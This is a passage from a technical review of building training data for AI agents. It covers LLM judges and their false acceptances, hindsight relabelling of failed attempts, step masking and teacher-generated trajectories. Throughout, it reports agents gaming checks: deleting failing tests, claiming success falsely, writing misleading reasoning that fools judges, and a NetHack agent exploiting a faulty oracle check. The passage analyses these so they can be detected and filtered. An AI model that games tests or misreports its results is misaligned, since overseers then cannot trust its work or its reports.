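For 90% precision on the hard tasks, the left side is 9 and $p/(1-p)$ is 1/19, so $R$ must be 171 times $F$. With a recall of 0.80, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in 200 failures. Jev 1.14 is well short of that. If a quarter of its test attempts succeeded, its false-positive rate was about 2.5%. On the hard tasks, it would then have a precision of about 52% and keep 27 of the 50 successes.

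A single false-positive rate for all tasks is a simplification. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalysed the verdicts of 14 judges from Lù and colleagues' benchmark. On average, the judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved. With rates of 12.4% on the hard tasks and 24% on the ordinary ones, and the same recall, the invented judge's precision would be 25% on hard tasks and 59% on ordinary ones, a smaller gap than with a single rate because precision on the ordinary tasks falls.

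The judges also accepted more failures from stronger agents, whose failures look more convincing. GPT-4o's false-positive rate ranged from 4.7% to 17.9%, depending on which agent it was judging. When a team collects new attempts in rounds, the error rate it measured in the first round is therefore likely to go out of date as its agent improves.

### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call the tendency to approve flawed attempts "agreement bias". They had 14 model configurations judge about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks, then compared the judgments with the results of the benchmarks' scoring scripts, after correcting errors in the web scripts. Recall was between 80% and 96%. False-positive rates ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite, all above the 12% in the invented example. The bias appeared whether or not the judge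 and agent came from the same model family, and it was worse when the judge was weak or the agent was strong.

The verdicts available to the judge made some difference. On web tasks, one judge accepted 64% of failures when it could answer only success or failure, and 53% when it could also answer "partial success", which the researchers counted as failure. Instructions to reason step by step hardly helped, and the judges often wrote reasoning that excused the mistake.

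The same models could usually describe correct behaviour when asked in the abstract, so the researchers proposed a two-step remedy called self-grounded verification. The model first sees only the task and the opening screen, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then reads the whole attempt and judges it using that description. For the date parser, the description might say that the parser should accept written months, the other formats should still work and the tests should stay unchanged. That last requirement gives the model a reason to look for a deleted test.

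The remedy lowered the false-positive rate of every model. GPT-5's rate fell from 22% to 13%, while its recall went from 86% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 45% to 24%, but its recall dropped six points. Some of that lost recall may be desirable. When an agent is asked for the cheapest product and buys the first search result, the scripts count the attempt as a success if that product happens to be the cheapest. The stricter judge rejects the attempt because the agent never compared prices, and a team that plans to train on it would probably want it rejected too.

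On the hard tasks in the invented log, these figures would raise GPT-5's precision from 17% to 26%. That is a good improvement for one extra prompt, but most accepted attempts would still be failures.

### Testing a judge against clean runs

A high rejection rate on failed attempts can mean that a judge detects faults, or only that it rejects many attempts of any kind. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, distinguished these cases using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each refund request correctly, and a program then changed one step and replayed the rest, so each faulty run had a matching clean run. The faults included refunding without the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount and adding an invented promise to the reply. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

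One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six fault types do not change the reply, so the judge received the same text for a faulty run as for its clean twin (the same run without the fault) and could not tell them apart. It rejected between 34% and 76% of the runs with those faults, and it rejected their clean twins just as often. Mohammadi measures detection as the share of faulty runs rejected minus the share of their clean twins rejected. This difference was zero for those four fault types and 0.16 over all six.

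The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It rejected every run with one of those four faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instructions mattered as well as the extra information. When the model saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference in rejection rate between runs with those four faults and clean runs fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

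The step-checking judge still did not reliably check the reply against the record. The invented promises came in four wordings, and it rejected one of them every time and the other three once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

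Faults that a program inserts may also be easier to detect than real ones. When Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 requests, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs. The step-checking judge rejected six of them and accepted the other seven, all of which had stopped early with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The reply-only judge rejected 11 of the 13, but also rejected 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed.

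A coding team can build the same test from its own log. The team takes attempts that people have confirmed as successful, undoes the decisive edit in each and reruns the remaining commands, so that the broken version contains real test output. If a judge rejects the broken attempts no more often than the originals, it is not detecting these failures.

### Whether the judge should read the agent's reasoning

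Most of these judges read what the agent wrote about its own progress. To measure how much the final page adds, Lù and colleagues withheld it from a GPT-4o mini judge. The judge's precision was 60.7% without the page, 61.5% with its accessibility tree and 64.5% with its screenshot, so most of the information behind the verdicts must have come from the actions and the agent's own account.

That account is often wrong. In one attempt, an agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and accepted the attempt. These agents were probably mistaken, but the effect on the training data is the same as if they had lied.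 *GAMING THE JUDGE* (2026) found that misleading reasoning can sharply raise a judge's false-positive rate.

Hiding an agent's reasoning from the judge can remove the clearest evidence of cheating, such as a statement that the agent will delete a failing test because it cannot fix the code. Mohammadi cites work in which monitors that read an agent's reasoning far outperformed monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. Hiding the reasoning also does not fully remove agreement bias, since Andrade and colleagues found this bias in judges that saw screenshots and actions without the agent's own text.

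One compromise is to have a judge decide from the actions and observations whether the attempt succeeded. A separate pass then reads the agent's reasoning and can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. An admission of cheating would still count against the agent, but an unsupported claim of success would not help it. This would not catch every error, and the second pass would reject some honest attempts in which the agent considered a shortcut but did not take it.

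Another option is to give the judge better evidence than the agent's account. *AJ-Bench* (2026) evaluates judges that use tools to inspect the environment. For recorded attempts, this works only if the team saved the environment's final state, because a text log doesn't include the contents of files the agent never opened.

### From the judge's notes to a verdict

A judge can detect a failure and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated conversations to study an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch, the automatic quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects, such as items in the cart that nobody had ordered.

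The judge's failure to notice bugs explains little of this. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described faults in order confirmation or the state of the cart. The scoring form had fields only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

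Counting every note as a failure would be too strict. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while two people who independently labelled 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, so many of the notes may be false alarms. For a training log, the scoring form should have a separate entry for each way an attempt can fail, such as changing the tests or making an unsupported claim in the final message. The team then has to decide which entries are grounds for rejecting an attempt and check that rule against human verdicts.

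### Agreement between judges and the use of votes

Teams often check a judge by comparing it with another model. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained agents to give their helper agents only the access they need. GLM-5.2 acted as the judge and filtered 4,413 generated trajectories down to 2,871. The researchers then had GPT-6 Sol judge a random 100 of the unfiltered trajectories, and the two models agreed on 91% of the verdicts. The researchers take this as support for using GLM-5.2 as a practical filter.

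Agreement of 91% shows that the verdicts do not depend much on which of the two models gives them, but not that they are right. In each of the nine disagreements exactly one judge was wrong, so the judges' average accuracy can't exceed 95.5%, but it could be much lower. Suppose that 100 hard attempts include five successes, and both judges accept those five and the same 20 failures because the closing messages are persuasive. They agree on every attempt, yet their precision is 20%. Shared errors are a real risk here because both models read the same material under the same criteria. The study's training results are better evidence for the filter, since replacing it with random selection made the trained agent worse. That shows that the judge beats chance, but not how many failures it accepted.

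Comparing a judge with people is more informative. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 100 trajectories and found accuracies of 89% for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness. But these were reference ("gold") trajectories, which are presumably mostly good, so a judge that approves nearly everything would do well. When one label dominates, high agreement can also be largely due to chance. The two people who labelled the coffee-shop conversations agreed on 90% of them, but defects were so rare that they would have agreed on 74% by chance.

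The team therefore needs human verdicts on both successes and failures. The sample of 200 hard attempts that people have already checked gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate, because about 190 of them failed. A measured rate of 12% would be accurate to within about five points. Recall is much harder to estimate from only ten successes. If the judge accepts eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

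Another common approach is to ask the judge several times and combine the verdicts. A majority vote accepts an attempt if most verdicts are positive, and a unanimous vote accepts it only if all are. How much this helps depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. The table applies both rules to the invented judge on the hard tasks. In the last row, the judge always accepts the same 6% of failed attempts, which account for half of its false acceptances.

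| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 80% | 12% | 26% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 90% | 4% | 54% |
| Unanimous three, independent errors | 51% | 0.2% | 94% |
| Unanimous three, half of the false acceptances shared | 51% | 6% | 31% |

Requiring unanimity gives excellent precision when errors are independent, but it discards nearly half of the successes. When half of the false acceptances are shared, it discards just as many successes but raises precision by only five points.

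The evidence suggests that errors are shared across verdicts. Andrade and colleagues found that majority voting changed false-positive rates by only about one percentage point, because a single verdict was right on just 48% of failed web attempts. In Mohammadi's test, a majority of three tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three verdicts missed 32 of those. Requiring unanimous acceptance raised the share of these faults rejected from 16% to 36%, while the share of clean runs accepted fell only from 99% to 98%. Mohammadi chose that rule after seeing the votes, so the result may overstate its benefit. Recall also fell so little because the judge almost never rejected a clean run. A judge with 80% recall would lose more, unless its wrong rejections were also shared across verdicts.

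On a log of this size, the team may not need votes for the hard tasks. People can check all 154 hard attempts that the judge accepts and find the 40 real successes among them. Without the judge, they would have to read 1,000 records.

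## Relabelling recorded trajectories with an annotator

The judge rejects 2,874 of the 4,000 attempts in the invented log. About 2,684 of those really failed, and filtered fine-tuning would discard them all. An annotator may make them useful without running the agent again. It can write a new goal that a failed attempt did achieve, mark which steps were sound, or state which of two attempts is better.

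### New goals for failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling comes from a 2017 technique called hindsight experience replay, which replaces the goal an agent missed with the outcome it reached. For a robot arm, a program can copy the arm's final position into the goal field. A language agent's goal is a written request, so relabelling requires working out what the attempt achieved and phrasing that as a request a user might make. *AgentHER*, a preprint by Liang Ding of the University of Sydney, uses language models for this in a four-stage pipeline.

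The pipeline starts with failure detection, which sorts failed attempts into six types, such as incomplete work, a violated constraint or a tool error. It drops attempts whose observations contain nothing useful or that have major faults such as invented observations. Each remaining attempt gets a weight between 0.3 and 1, so that worse attempts count for less in training. Either a keyword matcher or a language model can do the sorting. It is unclear which one produced the main results, because the cost audit includes a model call for every attempt, while in the ablations the language model is an upgrade that adds 0.9 points.

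For outcome extraction, GPT-4o mini is instructed to list only the agent's achievements that the observations support. For a failed attempt at a date-parser task, the list might include that two-digit years now parse correctly and that eleven of twelve tests pass.

GPT-4o mini then turns the list into a new request and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1. Its prompt includes the original request only as a guide to style, with an instruction to match its complexity. Qwen2.5-72B reads the new request alongside the full trajectory and gives its own rating. Both ratings are supposed to reach a threshold, and GPT-4o mini gets up to three tries. Giving Qwen2.5-72B the full trajectory is sensible because GPT-4o mini worked from a summary that may contain errors.

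The packaging stage stores the new goal with the unchanged trajectory as an example to imitate. It also builds a DPO preference pair from the same trajectory under two requests, with the new goal preferred to the original, whereas DPO normally compares two responses to one request. This pushes down the probability of every step under the original goal, including steps needed for that goal, such as opening the right file. Even so, removing the preference training lowered success by 2.5 points.

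Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a code-hosting service. The relabelling pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failures (71.5%). It took about 26 minutes and cost $2.98.

### How much the new goals help

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "+7.6–11.4%" over training on successes alone, and the results tables show that these are percentage points. On WebArena, the four models gained between 7.6 and 8.7 points. GPT-4o gained 7.6, rising from 22.3% to 29.9%, or about a third more tasks. The 11.4-point gain comes from ToolBench, a benchmark for calling web services, where a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 61.2% to 72.6%.

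The full set of results for the 7-billion-parameter model on WebArena helps to explain the gain:

| Training | Success on 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The 3,000 failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| The 500 successes | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random goals | 20.4% |
| Relabelling without a confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| Relabelling, imitation only | 24.0% |
| Full pipeline | 26.5% |

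Training on trajectories labelled with random goals scored 2.6 points higher than training on the successes alone. Ding describes random goals as harmful because they scored 6.1 points below the full pipeline, but the 2.6-point gain suggests that some of the improvement has little to do with accurate goals. The model may be learning how to write valid actions and read web pages. The fairest single comparison is probably between imitation learning with and without relabelled data, which puts the benefit of relabelling at 6.2 points.

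The full gain of 8.7 points is about 17 of the 200 test tasks. The reported spread of under half a point reflects differences between training runs but not the choice of test tasks. That choice alone could shift the gap by up to about eight points in either direction, or somewhat less because both models attempted the same tasks. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size because it recurs across four models and two benchmarks.

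Current agents may not see the same gain. GPT-3.5 produced the original failures, and all the trained models date from 2024. When the trained 7-billion-parameter model collected the next two batches of failures itself, the share the pipeline accepted fell to 68.4% and then 66.0%. Those rounds added 1.4 and 0.3 points. Failures from better agents seem harder to relabel.

### Testing the quality checks

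The published algorithm in *AgentHER* can let unchecked goals into the training data. If the writer rates a goal slightly below the threshold, the program keeps it as a fallback without sending it to the checker. If no later try passes both models, the fallback enters the training data as long as its rating is at least 80% of the threshold. With the threshold of 0.5 that worked best, a goal that the writer itself rated 0.45 could get in unchecked, even after the checker had rejected another goal rated 0.9. The paper's text describes the fallback more loosely, in a way that could also admit goals the checker rejected. *AgentHER* does not report how many pairs entered this way. A team copying the design should remove the fallback, since doing so loses only some data.

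Three doctoral students rated a sample of relabelled attempts to measure precision. They judged 133 of 137 accepted WebArena pairs (97.1%) valid. With only four invalid pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. The claim that a second model reduces label errors from 5.9% to 2.9% is similarly uncertain, because it is based on a comparison of ten bad pairs with four.

Four of the eight percentages in that evaluation are also impossible for the stated sample sizes. For example, the paper reports that 96.0% of 132 ToolBench pairs were valid, but 126 valid pairs would be 95.5% and 127 would be 96.2%. Unstated weighting or an error in the table could explain this. The WebArena figure of 97.1% is possible for its sample size.

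Ding also gives a bound on the damage from bad labels. If $p$ is the precision, $\Delta$ the gain from perfectly valid labels and $\varepsilon$ the harm from invalid ones, the expected gain is at least

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

At a precision of 97.1%, this bound stays positive until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 33 times $\Delta$. The paper never measures $\varepsilon$, but its ablations allow a rough estimate. The full pipeline gained 8.7 points with 2.9% invalid labels, and the version without a confidence threshold gained 4.5 points with 15.0% invalid. Treating the bound as an equality and solving gives a $\Delta$ of about 9.7 points and an $\varepsilon$ of about 25. An invalid label would then do about 2.6 times as much harm as a valid one does good, and relabelling would help at any precision above roughly 72%.

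That estimate is crude because the two versions also differed in how many pairs they accepted. It also assumes that each bad label does an average amount of damage, independently of the others. A hundred bad labels that all reward deleting a test would be much worse than a hundred unrelated mistakes.

### Marking the steps

Step marks keep the original goal and let the policy learn from the sound parts of a failed attempt. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested this on coding agents. Claude 4 Sonnet read each failed attempt and labelled every step good, unnecessary or harmful. The researchers call it a critic, but it marks what a step did and does not estimate future reward. Training then minimises

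$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. A harmful step therefore stays in the history that the model reads, but the model doesn't learn to produce it. If an agent breaks the date parser and then repairs it, the policy can learn the repair without learning the bad edit.

The log consisted of 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts at synthetic repair tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on different parts of it and then attempted SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests:

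| Training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed attempts, every step | 28.5% |
| Failed attempts, without harmful steps | 29.7% |
| Successful attempts | 30.9% |
| Both, every step | 28.5% |
| Both, without harmful steps in the failed attempts | 32.2% |
| Both, without harmful steps in any attempt | 29.4% |

The headline gain of 3.7 points is relative to training on everything. Relative to training on the successes alone, the gain is 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.3. Two models that differ only in their training seed differ by 1.1 points on average. Slinko and colleagues describe repeated training only for the models that learned from failed attempts alone. For those models, masking raised the average by 1.1 points. The improvement looks real but small, and annotating the 5,000 failures cost $660.

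Failed attempts were good training data even without marks, raising the model's score from 7.0% to 28.5%. A manual check of 20 trajectories found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes, which helps to explain the gain. The strong model that produced the attempts mostly acted competently, so a log from a weaker agent could contain far more bad steps.

On 444 steps that people had labelled, the annotator found only 28% of the harmful ones, and it was right about 60% of the steps it marked as harmful. If 24% of the 444 steps were harmful, masking the marked steps would remove about 30 of 107 harmful steps from training, along with 20 acceptable ones. The harmful share of the remaining steps would fall only from 24% to just under 20%.

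Extending the masking to successful attempts lowered the result by 2.8 points, even though the annotator marked only 4.1% of the steps in those attempts as harmful. Random variation between training runs may account for part of the drop. Another possible cause is the annotator's instructions, which tell it to imagine the shortest correct solution and compare every step with that. An indirect step that worked can then look harmful. A team should use an annotator's marks only on failed attempts until the annotator has passed a check on successful ones.

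Masking a harmful step is not enough if the agent never repairs the damage. If an agent deletes a failing test and the annotator masks only the deletion, the policy still learns to report success after a deletion. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a stronger model monitor the agent as it works. When that model detects an error, it writes a reflection and a corrected action, and the attempt continues from there. Training masks the error and keeps the correction. This guarantees an example of recovery, but it needs a live environment, so a team can't apply it to an existing log.

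A label can also include more than a judgement of whether a step was good. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each step of robot and navigation tasks with its progress, its quality and how to correct the movement. They generate these labels with rules that combine prepared phrases, because they consider free-form labels from a language model more expensive and less consistent. Coding logs contain fewer measurements that such rules could use, but a program can still detect some events without a model, such as an edit to a test file.

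### Preferences between attempts or moments

An annotator can also compare two items, which is often easier than judging one. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) applied this to NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2 compared pairs of messages from recorded games and either chose the more promising one or declined to choose. *Motif* then trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, which pulled the two messages' scores together when Llama 2 had declined to choose. An agent trained by live play on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the game score.

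*Motif* annotated recordings, but its policy still learned online. Later related methods can avoid online learning. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) starts from recorded trajectories without rewards and uses a vision-language model to compare short segments of them. It then trains the policy directly on these preferences through contrastive preference learning, without a reward model or new interaction with the environment.

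For agents that call tools, the comparison usually covers whole attempts. *FinTrace* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare an agent's attempt at a financial task with a reference attempt, in random order because models can favour whichever response comes first. The pipeline keeps a pair for DPO only if Claude ranks the reference higher. This removes some noise, but the policy can never learn from a case where its own attempt was better. If Claude ranks the reference higher for a superficial reason such as tone, the filter still keeps the pair.

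*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that preferences reveal only differences in return. Even a perfect annotator's rankings therefore don't show whether any attempt succeeded. Rankings can still help when every attempt at a task failed, for example by placing an attempt that passes eleven tests above one that passes nine.

The annotator also needs to know the goal. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) used *Motif*'s method as a baseline in a grid game where each mission is a short instruction, and hid the mission from the annotator. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons predicted new ones with 50.2% accuracy, which is about chance. In 78.8% of its responses, the annotator referred to a task or goal it had never seen. In one pair with identical observations, it preferred doing nothing to picking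 up an object because it assumed the mission was to walk somewhere. In NetHack, Llama 2 did well even without hints about the game, presumably because killing monsters and finding new rooms are almost always progress. Coding tasks are more like the grid game, since the same edit can be right for one request and wrong for another.

When a comparison depends on a calculation, the annotator should use code to do it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) asked models to compare paths on a grid by how often each visited a goal square. Several open models did badly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1, which could write and run code, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. A short script could make a comparison this simple without a language model.

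### What relabelling adds to coverage

Relabelling trajectories with new goals pairs recorded behaviour with new requests. If nobody in the log asked for two-digit years, an attempt relabelled with that request gives the policy its first example of it. The trajectory notation includes the instruction in the state, so a new goal formally creates new states, but the observations, the actions and the links between them stay the same.

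Ding sorted the goals into 18 topics and found that the relabelled goals covered 14, compared with 11 for the original successes. There were 2,144 relabelled goals and 500 successes, so part of the difference probably comes from the larger sample.

Step marks add usable steps under the original goals, which matters most for hard tasks. If the training data includes every failed attempt in the invented log, with harmful steps masked, hard tasks make up a quarter of the training attempts, compared with about 5% when it includes only successes. Preferences don't add goals or steps, but they let training use comparisons between attempts that filtering would discard.

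Relabelling doesn't produce a successful trajectory for a hard task that has none. It may turn the failed attempts into demonstrations of neighbouring tasks, which are usually easier. *AgentHER*'s test tasks did not overlap with its training tasks, so training on these demonstrations seems to help with other tasks to some extent. The results don't show whether it helps with tasks that no recorded attempt solved.

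### How labels go wrong

The easiest way to make a failed attempt match a goal is to drop the requirement it didn't meet. In one of *AgentHER*'s two worked examples, a user asks for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and is open after 9 pm on Sundays. The new goal is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. It omits the Michelin star and the opening time, despite the instruction to match the original goal's complexity.

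The paper's other example appears to be a mislabelled attempt. An agent has to list the user's open issues on a project that have had no update in 30 days. It finds 11 open issues, filters for those updated within the last 30 days, gets eight, and reports eight open issues, none of them stale. The other three must be stale, so the agent applied the filter backwards. The new goal is to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with ratings of 0.86 and 0.91, because all 11 issues appear in the observations, but the agent's final answer mentions only eight. A policy trained on this pair would learn to apply an unnecessary filter and leave out three results.

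The error arises partly because the checker is told to verify that the observations support every claim in the new goal, rather than that the agent delivered what the goal requires. A vague goal contains few claims and passes easily. "Look into the date parser" would fit nearly every attempt at that task, including those that stopped after opening one file. A team can limit this drift toward vague goals by counting the requirements in the old and new goals and capping the share of pairs in which the new goal has fewer. It should also have the checker assess the final answer separately.

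A relabelled goal can also describe an outcome the agent reached by luck. Suppose a test fails at random nine times in ten, and an agent that has fixed nothing reruns it until it passes. An annotator could accurately label this trajectory with the goal "get this test to pass". If it relabels only the attempts that ended in a pass, the training data will show rerunning as a strategy that always works. The agent's written reasoning causes a related problem because it still refers to the old goal. In the issues example, the policy would be trained to reason about stale issues in response to a request that never mentions age.

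Relabelling can turn cheating into a demonstration even when the new label is accurate. If an agent deletes the only failing test, the log shows a suite with no failures, and "make the test suite run without failures" correctly describes the result. A judge may already have rejected the attempt under its original goal, but relabelling would return it to the training data. Attempts that changed tests or other protected files should therefore be removed before annotation, which a program can do by checking which files changed.

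These errors are harder to catch when the same model writes and approves a label, because the misreading that produced the label will probably also make it look right. Retries also let more errors through. If a checker wrongly accepts one false goal in ten, three independent tries raise the chance of accepting a false goal to 27%. In *AgentHER*, replacing the separate checker with a second pass by the same model lowered success by 0.5 points, or about one test task.

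A stricter check is to run the agent on the new goal. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) does this and reports that about half of the failed attempts become passes, although its figures for the resulting mix imply closer to a third. A failed rerun does not prove the new goal wrong, because the agent may have done worse the second time. A rerun also produces a new trajectory, so it requires a working environment as well as a log.

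An agent can exploit the combination of a reward learned from preference labels and another reward. Klissarov and colleagues gave their NetHack agent the learned reward and a reward for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse, hallucinate, and wait until a nearby monster looked like the oracle, which the game's check accepted. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick. The annotator's preferences had taught the agent to survive long enough to exploit the faulty check. When the researchers reworded the annotator's prompt without changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to find the real oracle.

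## Generating new trajectories with a teacher model

About 60 of the 100 hard tasks in the invented log have no successful attempt. Relabelling can't produce one, but a stronger teacher model might. The team lets the teacher attempt tasks in the real environment, then trains its own, usually smaller, model on the successes.

### The steps of a teacher pipeline

The team first needs tasks. It can reuse those in its log, or have a language model explore the environment and propose new ones. For the repository with the date parser, a new task might be to add support for week numbers or make an error message clearer. The team also needs a way to check whether each task was completed successfully.

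The teacher then attempts every task several times, because its output varies between attempts. If it solves a task in 17% of attempts, ten attempts have about an 84% chance of including at least one success. A scorer rejects the failures. In coding, the scorer is usually a verifier, and *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) lists four projects that select teacher trajectories with executable checks.

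Finally, the team removes near-identical trajectories and limits how many it keeps per task. Without a limit, tasks that the teacher solves every time would dominate the training data. The team uses the remaining trajectories for filtered fine-tuning, either alone or with the successful ones from the original log.

Building environments in which code can run is often the slow part of generating coding trajectories. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) avoids some of that work by collecting a very large set of teacher trajectories without executing code, for breadth, and a much smaller set with execution. Its pool has over 180,000 tasks from more than 3,500 repositories, and only some of the tasks have a working environment.

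### A web pipeline and a coding pipeline

*Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) collected data on the five websites of WebArena. Its program keeps a list of pages it has found but not yet explored. For each page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet interacts with the site and proposes tasks that lead to neighbouring pages, while Claude and GPT-4o propose tasks to carry out on the page itself. Claude then tries each task up to three times, and the program drops the task if a judge based on GPT-4o accepts none of the attempts. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, make further attempts at the remaining tasks. The program adds any new pages reached in successful attempts to its list.

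The cheaper models start half of their attempts on the page where the task arose and half on the site's home page. Starting on the right page saves the model from having to find it, which raised success rates, especially for pages deep in a site and for Qwen, the weakest of the three models. Qwen, which Gandhi and Neubig then trained, supplied 30% of the successful trajectories and Claude only 34%, so the strong model's main contribution was arguably to find tasks worth attempting.

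In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built a coding pipeline that starts with the environment. They set up working installations of 128 Python projects and put bugs into them. A language model made some bugs by rewriting a function or undoing a past change to the project, and a program made others by removing a condition, swapping an operator or combining several smaller bugs. A bug became a task only if it broke at least one previously passing test, which about half of the candidates did. A language model then described the bug in the style of a user's report. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work.

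Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 8,686 of those tasks, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful attempts per task, because training on many successes from the same task made the model worse.

| | Gandhi and Neubig | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3,422 | 8,686 |
| Attempts | 26,749 | 17,906 |
| Accepted as successes | 9,504 (36%) | 6,457 (36%) |
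| Used for training | 9,504 | 5,016 |
| Scorer | Judge | Verifier |
| Trained model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Benchmark | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
| Success before training | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| Success after training | 21.7% | 40.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.4% | 58.2% |

Both gains are large, but the coding result is better evidence. Yang and colleagues excluded the benchmark's 12 projects from training, so the model was tested on unfamiliar code. The web model was tested on the same five sites that the pipeline had explored. It solved 5.3% of 300 tasks on other, live websites, only four more tasks than a model trained on data from an earlier method (4.0%). The web data is also probably less clean. Judges based on GPT-4o reached about 70% precision at best in tests by Lù and colleagues, so many of the 9,504 accepted trajectories may be failures.

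Tasks that the teacher solves more often can produce worse training data. Yang and colleagues gave the teacher 1,000 tasks of each of four bug types. Bugs that a language model had added on request were the easiest and produced 802 successful trajectories, compared with 557 for bugs made by undoing earlier code changes. But when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 507 trajectories of each type, the easiest bugs gave the worst result, 5.7% on the benchmark, compared with 9.2% for undone changes.

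### Where coverage grows

Generated trajectories add the most coverage when they come from many different starting pages or repositories. Gandhi and Neubig fixed the number of proposed tasks at 30 per site and varied the number of starting pages. Agents visited 183 different pages across the five sites when all 30 tasks came from one starting page, and 260 when two tasks came from each of 15 starting pages. Yang and colleagues trained on 700 trajectories drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories. A team with a fixed budget should therefore probably add repositories before adding more attempts in the ones it has.

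The tasks should also resemble those the agent will face. *From Procedures to Permissions*, which trained agents to limit their helpers' access, compared its own data with equal amounts of other teams' data on two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, one model's score rose from 28.1% to 33.7% with data from Yang and colleagues and to 34.8% with the paper's own data, probably a difference of one task. The gap was wider on SkillsBench, which tests the use of written procedures like those the paper's data was based on. Yang and colleagues' data led to a score of 6.9% there, compared with 10.3% for the paper's own.

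Tasks that the teacher cannot solve add nothing to the training data. The coding pipeline keeps one to three trajectories for each solved task, so its 5,016 trajectories cover at most 5,016 of the 8,686 tasks. At least 3,670 tasks, or 42%, therefore contributed no data. The web pipeline dropped 403 tasks after Claude failed at them. Some were presumably impossible, since language models sometimes propose actions that a site doesn't support, but others may have been possible and too hard for Claude.

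The spread of a teacher's successes across tasks affects how many of the 60 empty tasks in the invented log it would fill. Suppose the teacher makes ten attempts at each task and succeeds in 17% of attempts on average, the rate Yang and colleagues measured for their hardest tasks. If all 60 tasks are equally hard for it, about 51 will get a successful trajectory. If it succeeds in 34% of attempts on half of the tasks and never on the other half, about 30 will stay empty however many attempts it makes.

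New attempts can also use what earlier ones revealed. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares independent attempts with two ways of using earlier attempts. In one, the coding agent reads a message compiled from them, and the message stays in the training record. In the other, the earlier attempts guide collection, but the coding agent never sees them. The second design suits training better in principle, because the trained model will have no such message when it works on a new issue.

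Filtering also shifts the data towards easy tasks, as it did in the invented log. Claude succeeded in 58.6% of attempts at easy coding tasks, 41.0% at medium ones and 17.0% at hard ones. With the same number of attempts at each level, about half of the accepted trajectories would come from easy tasks and 15% from hard ones. On web tasks, accepted trajectories averaged 4.1 steps and rejected ones 9.1, close to the limit of ten, so the model trained mostly on short tasks.

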